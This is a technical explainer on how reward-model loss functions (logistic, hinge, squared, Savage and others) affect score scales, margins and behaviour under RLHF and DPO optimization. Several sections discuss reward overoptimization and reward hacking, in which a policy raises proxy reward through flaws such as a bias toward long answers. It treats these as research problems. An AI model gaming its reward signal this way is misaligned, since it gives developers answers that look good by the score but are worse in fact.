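# How the choice of loss function shapes reward model behavior at the extremes

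## Reward models, their training loss and what happens when they are optimized

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score for the answer's quality. Developers of language models use these scores where no program can check quality, such as when judging whether a reply is helpful. They collect comparisons in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two answers, train the network to give the picked answers higher scores, and then adjust the language model until its own answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2026), in a textbook of the same name, credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release.

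The reward model's score is a stand-in for the quality it is meant to measure, so researchers call the score the proxy reward and the quality the true reward. How closely the two agree depends partly on the loss function, the formula that assigns a penalty to each scoring mistake during training. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty, so the loss function determines which mistakes are heavily penalized and which can remain after training.

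### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer. A training set holds thousands of such records, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The network must learn scores that fit these choices, because the records contain no scores.

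Developers usually build the network by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number, the score. The margin of a pair is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. It is positive when the network ranks the pair as the annotator did and negative when the network reverses that ranking.

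A statistical assumption links margins to choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), averaged over all pairs.

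Suppose the network scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. With the scores swapped, the margin is −0.8, the probability is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The slope of the loss determines the size of the correction. For the logistic loss, the magnitude of the slope equals the predicted probability of the answer the annotator rejected, which is 0.31 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.69 for the wrongly ranked one. Training therefore keeps widening the margin of a correctly ranked pair, but with smaller and smaller corrections.

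Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these figures. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the comparisons give no basis for comparing scores across prompts. Liu and colleagues note that if the network computes its score as a weighted sum of fixed features, training is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. If the preferred and rejected answers never differ in some feature, the data don't determine its weight, so an answer from outside the training set that is extreme in that feature can get almost any score.

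The logistic loss is the default. Lambert reports in *Reward Modeling* that many popular works have modified it without settling on a better standard. Developers usually guard against overfitting through other parts of the training procedure. They commonly train for a single pass over the data and, when annotators rank several answers to one prompt, keep the resulting pairs together. For InstructGPT, for instance, OpenAI used 4 to 9 answers per prompt, which makes 6 to 36 closely related pairs, and averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs so that prompts with more answers did not count for more.

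### Optimizing a language model against the score

In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, written π: for each prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. The model before optimization is the reference policy, π_ref. The standard objective is to maximize

expected reward − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The second term is the KL penalty. A large beta holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small beta leaves it free to chase reward. The penalty has a practical purpose, since the reward model learned from answers that resemble those of the reference policy and is most accurate there.

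This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π*. For any policy π, the objective on a given prompt equals beta · log Z(x) − beta · KL(π ‖ π*). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π* itself. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

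The exponential magnifies differences in reward when beta is small. At beta = 1, the margin of 0.8 from the example multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.2. At beta = 0.1, it multiplies them by nearly 3,000. The exponential also magnifies errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by some amount e, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds against correctly scored ones by exp(e/beta). An overrating of 1, which may be only a modest error on a single training pair, multiplies those odds by about 22,000 at beta = 0.1.

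Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize, and it changes no parameters. The system samples n answers from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its divergence from the reference policy depends only on n and is usually computed as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats (natural-logarithm units) for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so stretching them without reordering them doesn't affect which answer it picks, but it does change the KL-penalized solution. A training loss that inflates score differences can therefore alter the result of reinforcement learning without altering the result of best-of-n.

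Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not need a separate reward model because it solves for the reward in terms of the policy. The implicit reward beta · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the reward for which π would be the optimal policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Training applies the logistic loss to the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

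### Overoptimization in the experiment of 2022

Optimizing against a proxy tends to help at first and then do harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of the turning point. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized against the proxies using best-of-n and PPO while tracking the gold score.

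The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Overoptimization is the stage at which the two diverge. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers settled on this form using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it held.

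Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

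Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. If the true reward and the noise had equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward. A decline requires either a different kind of noise or a proxy that becomes inaccurate outside its training data. They attribute the decline mainly to the second cause, and give the example of a reward model that has learned to favor long answers and keeps favoring longer ones even when the extra length no longer improves them.

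A 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with about half the error of a quadratic fit. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a more pronounced decline in best-of-n experiments when the labels contained noise or the proxy had less training data.

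In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with the logistic loss on up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 comparisons and 300,000. (For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well.) Their theory gives an upper bound of the same form, regardless of how the proxy is fitted. Within that theory, the choice of loss function cannot raise the bound, but it can affect how close the peak comes to it and how steeply the true reward falls afterwards. The theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent, whereas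 real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones.

### Where scalar reward models are used in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its initial training on text. For mathematics and code, they prefer verifiers, which are programs that compare a result with the known answer or run tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible and reserves learned reward models for open-ended cases such as helpfulness.

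Even there, an alternative to the scalar reward model is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgment, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes abandoning scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and having the model under training judge its own answers. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining rules, outcome reward models (which score the finished answer) and generative judges, and reports that the generative judges were harder to exploit but more variable. Scalar models also have an advantage in computation, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that generative judges need a lot of it when they reason at length before each verdict.

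Generative reward models can still be trained with the logistic loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model for tasks without a verifier and trains it on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss, which is another name for the logistic loss.

### Four meanings of "tail"

Discussions of extremes in reward modeling use the word "tail" for four different things.

- The tail of the loss is the stretch of its curve at large margins, for instance the penalty at a margin of 8 or of −8. Anyone can read it off the formula before training starts.
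- The tail of the data consists of answers that annotators rarely compared, perhaps because they have an unusual format or because the reference policy seldom writes them.
- The tail of the reward distribution is its top: the highest-scoring answers among all those that a policy produces. Best-of-n with a large n draws its answers from there.
- The tail of the error contains the largest gaps between proxy reward and true reward. Work on heavy-tailed error, in which huge gaps are more common than under a normal distribution, concerns this tail.

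Extreme margins, rare answers, top scores and large errors do not always occur together. A pair with a margin of −8 may be two ordinary answers with the wrong label. A rare answer may have an accurate score, and the top-scoring answer may be excellent. Some of the largest errors are scores that are too low, and optimization steers away from the answers that receive them. But there is reason to expect overlap. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that strong optimization drives a policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

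The argument that the loss matters depends on such an overlap. If different losses leave different errors in the trained reward model, these errors appear at high scores, and optimization selects high scores, then the choice of loss should affect reward hacking, in which answers get high proxy reward but are poor by the true reward. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, the data, the policy and the KL penalty, but not the loss.

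## What each loss penalizes at large positive and negative margins

Training a reward model on comparisons is a form of binary classification, or sorting inputs into two classes. As set out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the input is a pair of answers, A and B. The label is +1 if the annotator preferred A and −1 if the annotator preferred B, and the prediction is the score difference r_A − r_B. The margin, written z in the formulas below, is the label times the prediction.

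Ideally, training would minimize the number of wrongly ranked pairs. The 0–1 loss counts them by assigning 1 to any negative margin and 0 to any positive one, but it is flat on both sides of zero, so its slope can't guide training. Developers therefore minimize a substitute f(z), where z is the margin, that has a usable slope. Tang and colleagues require f to be decreasing at z = 0, so that training moves a tied pair in the right direction, but this leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the shape of f far from zero.

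### Seven losses and their slopes

Tang and colleagues compare the first six losses below. The seventh, the sigmoid loss, is the probability under the Bradley–Terry model that the rejected answer is preferred.

| Loss | f(z) | Slope f′(z) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | −1/(1 + exp(z)) | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 below z = 1, 0 above | SLiC |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | 2(z − 1) | IPO |
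| Exponential | exp(−z) | −exp(−z) | – |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | −2·max(0, 1 − z) | – |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | −2·exp(z)/(1 + exp(z))³ | – |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | −exp(z)/(1 + exp(z))² | – |

Three of these losses can be written in terms of s, the predicted probability of the rejected answer. The sigmoid loss is s, the Savage loss is s², and the logistic loss is −log(1 − s). As s approaches 1, the sigmoid and Savage losses level off at 1, while the logistic loss grows without limit.

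The last column lists DPO and two other methods that need no separate reward model. They replace z with beta·ρ, where ρ is the preferred answer's log(π/π_ref) minus the rejected answer's. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, and IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the squared loss. Tang and colleagues prove that minimizing one of these losses gives the same policy as fitting a reward with that loss and then optimizing it exactly under the KL penalty. Results about a loss therefore apply to both reward models and these methods, as long as training reaches the minimum.

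The original methods differ slightly from the table. According to *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), SLiC applies the hinge to the difference in the answers' log-likelihoods and adds a regularization term. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the IPO loss as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², which matches the squared loss up to a constant factor when beta = 2τ. The target is a fixed distance above the reference policy's preference, so a pair can reach zero loss and still be in the wrong order. For example, τ = 0.1 gives a target of ρ = 5. If the reference policy's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, the trained policy's is still 3 higher at zero loss.

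The next table evaluates each loss at four margins, with the slope in parentheses. A negative slope means that training raises the margin.

| Loss | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5.007 (−0.993) | 0.693 (−0.500) | 0.313 (−0.269) | 0.007 (−0.007) |
| Hinge | 6 (−1) | 1 (−1) | 0 (kink: −1 to 0) | 0 (0) |
| Squared | 36 (−12) | 1 (−2) | 0 (0) | 16 (+8) |
| Exponential | 148.4 (−148.4) | 1 (−1) | 0.368 (−0.368) | 0.007 (−0.007) |
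| Truncated quadratic | 36 (−12) | 1 (−2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Savage | 0.987 (−0.013) | 0.250 (−0.250) | 0.072 (−0.106) | 0.00004 (−0.00009) |
| Sigmoid | 0.993 (−0.007) | 0.500 (−0.250) | 0.269 (−0.197) | 0.007 (−0.007) |

At z = −5, the network gives the annotator's choice a probability below 1%, and the steepest loss has a slope more than 22,000 times that of the shallowest. Suppose training could move a single margin freely, at a speed equal to the size of the slope. Bringing the pair from −5 back to a tie would take 0.9 units of time under the squared loss, 1 under the exponential, 5 under the hinge, 6 under the logistic, 83 under the Savage loss and 158 under the sigmoid loss. Such slowness is a defect if the network is wrong, because the error persists. If the annotator was wrong, the slow response protects the network from the bad label, which is the usual argument for bounded losses.

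Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), designed the Savage loss for this purpose. It resembles a squared loss near zero and quickly becomes constant at strongly negative margins. In the form Tang and colleagues use, which contains exp(z), the slope is steepest at about z = −0.7, so the loss has most effect on pairs that the network ranks wrongly by a little. The original version has exp(2z) instead, which makes it flatter at strongly negative margins, with a slope of size 0.0002 at z = −5.

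Tang and colleagues describe all their losses as convex, but the Savage loss is convex only above z = −log 2 (about −0.69). A convex loss that slopes downward at zero must be at least as steep at every negative margin, so it grows without limit as the margin drops, whereas the Savage loss is bounded. The mistake about convexity does not affect their conclusion about large positive margins, which depends only on the sign of the slope there.

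*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested variants of the logistic loss on reward models. Focal loss multiplies the logistic loss by s^γ to concentrate training on hard pairs. With γ = 2, the slope at −5 hardly changes (−1.05), while the slope at +5 shrinks to less than a millionth in magnitude. A "tempered" variant replaces the logarithm, giving (1 − (1 − s)^(1−t))/(1 − t), which approaches the logistic loss as t approaches 1 and equals the sigmoid loss at t = 0. The paper's runs used a negative t, which makes the loss bounded and even less responsive to badly misranked pairs than the sigmoid loss.

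### Losses that keep raising the margin and losses that stop

Tang and colleagues sort losses into two classes by their slope at large positive margins. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses the slope is negative everywhere, so training never stops widening the margin. The sigmoid loss, which they do not consider, belongs with these. Under the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses, training stops widening the margin at z = 1. Beyond that point the hinge and the truncated quadratic are flat, and the squared loss pulls the margin back down. (The paper prints the condition for this class as f′ ≤ 0, but the argument requires f′ ≥ 0.)

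The squared loss penalizes confident, correct rankings. A pair at z = 5 has a loss of 16, the same as a pair ranked wrongly at z = −3. If one answer is far better than the other, training with this loss pushes the network to understate the difference.

The logistic loss never stops pushing the margin up, but the push is weak in practice. If the margin again moves freely, starting from zero, it reaches 5 after about 150 units of time and 10 only after about 22,000. Training usually makes a single pass over the data, which may end long before an individual margin becomes extreme, although pairs that share features push in the same direction and their effects add up.

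Rafailov and colleagues tried DPO without the factor that shrinks the update on well-ranked pairs, which amounts to a loss of −z with a slope of −1 at every margin. They report that removing the factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

The two classes of loss differ most in a small example from the original IPO work. It has three possible answers and a uniform reference policy, and the data always favor y1 over y2, y2 over y3 and y1 over y3. When Tang and colleagues trained policies on these pairs with beta = 1, those trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all converged to choosing y1 every time. The other three losses kept the policy closer to the reference. For the squared loss, setting the derivatives to zero gives probabilities of 56% for y1, 29% for y2 and 15% for y3. Gradient descent on the hinge loss from the uniform start converges to about 67%, 24% and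 9%.

The example depends on perfectly consistent labels. When annotators disagree about a pair, the opposing labels push its margin in opposite directions, and the margin settles at a finite value that varies by loss. Tang and colleagues therefore expect the logistic loss and similar losses to behave reasonably on real data, where preferences are almost never deterministic.

### What the Taylor expansion captures and what it leaves out

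A reader choosing between losses would like one number for how strongly each holds the policy near its starting point. Tang and colleagues get one by expanding the loss around ρ = 0, where the policy still equals the reference policy:

f(beta·ρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·beta·ρ + ½·f″(0)·beta²·ρ².

Since f′(0) is negative, the linear term falls as ρ rises, which moves the policy toward the preferred answer. The quadratic term is smallest at ρ = 0 and acts as the regularizer. Completing the square turns the expression, up to constants, into

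(|f″(0)/f′(0)|·beta·ρ − 1)².

This is the squared loss again, with beta multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. Any smooth loss with positive curvature at zero therefore behaves like IPO near the starting point, and this ratio determines the strength of its regularization. The logistic loss has slope −1/2 and curvature 1/4 at zero, so the ratio is 1/2, and DPO needs about twice the beta of IPO for the same regularization strength. A separate reward model has no reference policy, so the quadratic term instead pulls the two scores toward each other.

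The approximation is of little use at the extremes. For the logistic loss it predicts that training will stop at z = 2, where the true slope is still −0.12. The ratio also doesn't group the losses by their behavior at large margins. It equals 1 for the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses, although the slope of the exponential loss never reaches zero. It equals 0 for the hinge, whose slope does reach zero, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not suit the hinge. In their experiments the exponential loss regularized about as strongly as the logistic, and less strongly than the squared loss when beta was large, so for this loss the large-margin slope predicted the strength of regularization better than the ratio did.

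The quadratic term also differs from the KL penalty it is supposed to stand in for, because it averages ρ² over pairs in the dataset. The gradient of the KL divergence has the same form but averages over answers that the current policy produces. The quadratic term therefore does not directly penalize a policy for changing its probabilities for answers that nobody compared. Tang and colleagues construct a case with mixtures of three normal distributions in which the dataset version has several minima, some far from the reference policy. The two quantities agree best while the policy is close to its starting point.

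### Adding a margin term

Developers can also keep the logistic loss and shift it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, describes a reward model trained with

−log σ(z − m) = log(1 + exp(m − z)),

where σ is the logistic function and m depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. Annotators used four grades: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. The team tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large one (3, 2, 1 and 0).

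The margin term shifts the whole curve to the right by m. With m = 3, a pair at z = 3 gets the same push as a tied pair would without the term. At z = 5, the size of the slope is 0.12 instead of 0.007, about 18 times as large. The term therefore strengthens the logistic loss's tendency to spread scores apart for the pairs that already have the largest differences.

The gains in accuracy were small. On pairs that annotators had rated significantly better, accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small margins and 80.7% with the large ones. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% and 62.9%, respectively, and on the closest pairs the large margins did slightly worse than none (54.3% against 54.5%). The margins had a more visible effect on the scores, which moved toward the extremes and split into two clusters, more so with the larger margins. *Llama 2* warns that algorithms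 such as PPO can be sensitive to such a change. A KL-penalized policy responds to this stretching even though an accuracy test doesn't detect it. Meta dropped the margin term in the next generation, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites diminishing improvements as the amount of data grew.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets m using data on which of two preferences is stronger. The score difference on the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. The method holds this margin constant during the update, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

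*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that some margin is necessary. It considers two answers so alike that no network of the given type can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount ε. If ε = 0.01, the lowest achievable logistic loss is 0.688. A network that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but it has not learned which answer is better. A nearly minimal loss therefore does not guarantee a correct ranking. The proof puts all the data on one such pair, so it describes a worst case and does not predict results on real datasets.

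A uniform margin would force the network to score near-synonyms as far apart as answers with very different meanings, so Mohri and Zhong scale the margin with the distance in meaning between the answers. Their modified DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text. They also prove that losses that rise faster than the logistic, such as the squared loss and a cubed hinge, give better guarantees of correct ranking when a network has limited capacity to produce large margins. This result does not support using these losses when many labels are wrong, because a steep loss then gives the wrong labels more weight.

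### The distance between two answers inside the network

So far the slope f′(z) has stood for the size of a training update, but it is only one of two factors. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pair is f′(z) times the gradient of the margin with respect to the network's parameters. The final linear layer computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. The gradient of the margin with respect to w is simply h_preferred − h_rejected. For that layer, then,

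size of gradient = |f′(z)| · ‖h_preferred − h_rejected‖.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., ICML 2026) works this out for the logistic loss. For the rest of the network, it derives an upper bound of the same form, under a smoothness assumption. In practice, the distance also tracks the full gradient of the margin, with a correlation of 0.93 in one base model. In another, the correlation rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 after some training.

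When the network represents two answers similarly, the update is therefore small even if it ranks them wrongly. Take a misranked pair at z = −1 with a distance of 1, and a correctly ranked pair at z = 1 with a distance of 4. The logistic slopes are 0.73 and 0.27 in size, but multiplying by distance gives gradients of 0.73 and 1.08, so the correctly ranked pair has more influence. The difference is even larger in the effect on each pair's own margin, because a step on the final layer changes that margin in proportion to the slope times the square of the distance.

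Xie and colleagues found this pattern in RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients. One pair is two Go programs for finding a number's largest prime factor. They differ in a single variable name, which makes one of them wrong.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's logistic loss by

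μ / ‖h_preferred − h_rejected‖,

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. Training treats this weight as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by moving representations to change it. In the final layer the size of the gradient then depends on the prediction error alone, apart from the shared factor μ. The change in the pair's margin still grows with distance, but in proportion to it and no longer to its square.

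The experiments used two small base models, gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and two datasets of about 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, was as follows.

| Base model and training data | Average, logistic | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, logistic | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
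| Gemma, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

Across five runs with different random seeds on 40,000 pairs, the reasoning score rose by 5.16 points (±2.13) and the average by 1.46 (±0.61), with no clear change on safety. The average also rose on harder benchmarks, from 30.08 to 34.17 on RewardBench 2 but only from 50.82 to 51.33 on Preference Proxy Evaluations. By contrast, adding Llama 2-style rating-based margins to the logistic loss lowered the RewardBench average by about one point for both base models.

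Xie and colleagues also tested best-of-n with up to 402 samples per prompt, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. NormBT selected answers with higher gold scores than any of the logistic baselines did. This is some evidence that the gains persist under optimization, although Xie and colleagues did not train a policy against the reward models.

Part of NormBT's improvement may come simply from limiting large updates. Gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps the size of each update, raised Gemma's reasoning accuracy on Unified-Feedback from 75.41 to 77.96, nearly half of NormBT's gain. The runs also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas the Skywork team trained its reward models with AdamW, which rescales updates for each parameter. It is unclear how much NormBT would help under AdamW.

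NormBT gives more weight to pairs of similar answers, on the grounds that a small difference may decide whether an answer is correct. Mohri and Zhong instead propose requiring a smaller margin on such pairs, reasoning that near-synonyms deserve similar scores. Which approach suits a dataset depends on whether the small differences between its similar answers matter. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings from their data and caution that NormBT could amplify noise in datasets with many near-duplicates.

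## What reward scale each loss recovers from preference probabilities

The population minimizer is the reward margin at which the effects of conflicting labels on a pair balance, given unlimited data and no limit on the model. This margin depends on the loss, so two reward models trained on the same preferences with different losses can rank a pair of answers the same way but assign different margins between them.

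### Where the margin of a single pair settles

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and let z be the score difference r_A − r_B. A share p of the labels contributes f(z) to the average loss and the rest contribute f(−z), so the average is

p·f(z) + (1 − p)·f(−z).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p·f′(z) = (1 − p)·f′(−z). For the logistic loss this reduces to p = (1 − p)·exp(z), and therefore

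z = log(p/(1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of the preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it is the only minimizer when p lies strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 1 the log-odds are infinite, a case that finite data produce whenever an answer never loses.

Setting the derivative of the average squared loss to zero gives p(z − 1) + (1 − p)(z + 1) = 0, so z = 2p − 1. For the exponential loss, the same step gives p·exp(−z) = (1 − p)·exp(z), so z is half the log-odds. The average hinge loss is a straight line between z = −1 and z = 1, equal to 1 + (1 − 2p)z, so it is lowest at z = 1 for any p above one half and at z = −1 for any p below it. The hinge loss therefore recovers only which response is preferred and not how strongly.

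| Loss | Margin recovered | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 9.21 |
| Exponential | ½·log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 2p − 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| Hinge | sign of 2p − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | ±infinity | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Bounding the loss from each label does not bound the scores, as the last row shows for the sigmoid loss. If s is the predicted probability of B, the average sigmoid loss is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)s. This keeps falling as s approaches zero whenever p is above one half, even at p = 0.51. The Savage loss is also bounded, but its average, p·s² + (1 − p)(1 − s)², is lowest at s = 1 − p, which gives the same log-odds as the logistic loss.

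Between p = 0.99 and p = 0.9999, the share of dissenting annotators falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The logistic margin doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, while the squared-loss margin rises only from 0.98 to 0.9998. A KL-penalized policy with beta = 1 therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by 99 and 9,999 with logistic scores, but by 2.66 and 2.72 with squared-loss scores. No change in beta makes these two policies match at both probabilities. The exponential loss gives scores half the size of the logistic ones, so adjusting beta is enough to make those policies match, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling beta.

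When p is close to one half, every smooth loss with positive curvature at zero recovers a margin of about (2p − 1)·|f′(0)/f″(0)|, so the losses differ only by a constant factor. This factor, |f′(0)/f″(0)|, is the inverse of the ratio that Tang and colleagues used to measure regularization strength, so a loss that regularizes twice as strongly recovers margins half as large. The recovered margins differ substantially beyond this constant factor only when annotators are nearly unanimous.

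Even the log-odds scale depends on an assumption about annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator compares the true values of two answers after adding a personal bias to each, and that the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model. Preference probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 then correspond to reward gaps of 2.3 and 3.7 units, so the second gap is 1.6 times the first, whereas under Bradley–Terry it is twice the first. Either model can fit the preferences on a single pair perfectly, so distinguishing them requires overlapping comparisons among several answers.

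### From pairs to a score for every answer

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot set each margin separately. For any three answers A, B and C, the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C must equal the margin of A over C. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al.) identifies replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards as one of the two approximations RLHF relies on.

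Log-odds add up in this way exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that under this model, the logistic loss recovers the right preference probability for every pair annotators compare, no matter how often they compare it, provided the network can express the scores.

The targets of the squared loss fail to add up even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 2 each, the squared loss aims for margins of 0.76 and 0.76, but for 0.96 between A and C. Training has to compromise. Suppose both answers in each pair come independently from the same distribution μ. Up to a constant, the average loss is then the average squared gap between r(y) − r(y′) and 2p(y ≻ y′) − 1, where p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that y wins. Averaging the targets over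 opponents minimizes it:

r(y) = 2·p(y ≻ μ) + constant,

where p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y beats a random opponent. Tang and colleagues give this result without the factor of 2, which the (z − 1)² form of the loss requires.

The squared loss therefore scores answers by their win rate. All scores fall within a range of 2, and an answer that wins 99.99% of its comparisons scores only 0.02 above one that wins 99%. Scores also depend on the opponents, so adding many weak answers to the pool changes the gap between two good ones even when preferences between those two stay the same.

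If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, the squared loss can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose four answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and nearly all comparisons pair 0 with 2, 2 with 4, or 0 with 6. The squared loss fits a reward difference of about 0.76 to each of the first two pairs and 0.995 to the third. This places the answer with true reward 4 about 1.52 above the lowest answer, while the best answer is only 0.995 above it and ranks second. A few comparisons of the remaining pairs would not correct the order. The logistic loss recovers the true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6 from the same data.

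When no set of scores reproduces the preference probabilities, Pukdee and colleagues show that the logistic loss finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to them in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. They tested this on synthetic preferences by altering a Bradley–Terry dataset so that no scores could fit it while the closest fit stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the same target in both versions, but the average error in predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points in the original and 6.6 in the altered one. A larger network does not remove the error caused by this misfit. Wills and colleagues bound that error using how far the log-odds of answer A over B and of B over C are from summing to the log-odds of A over C, which depends only on the preferences.

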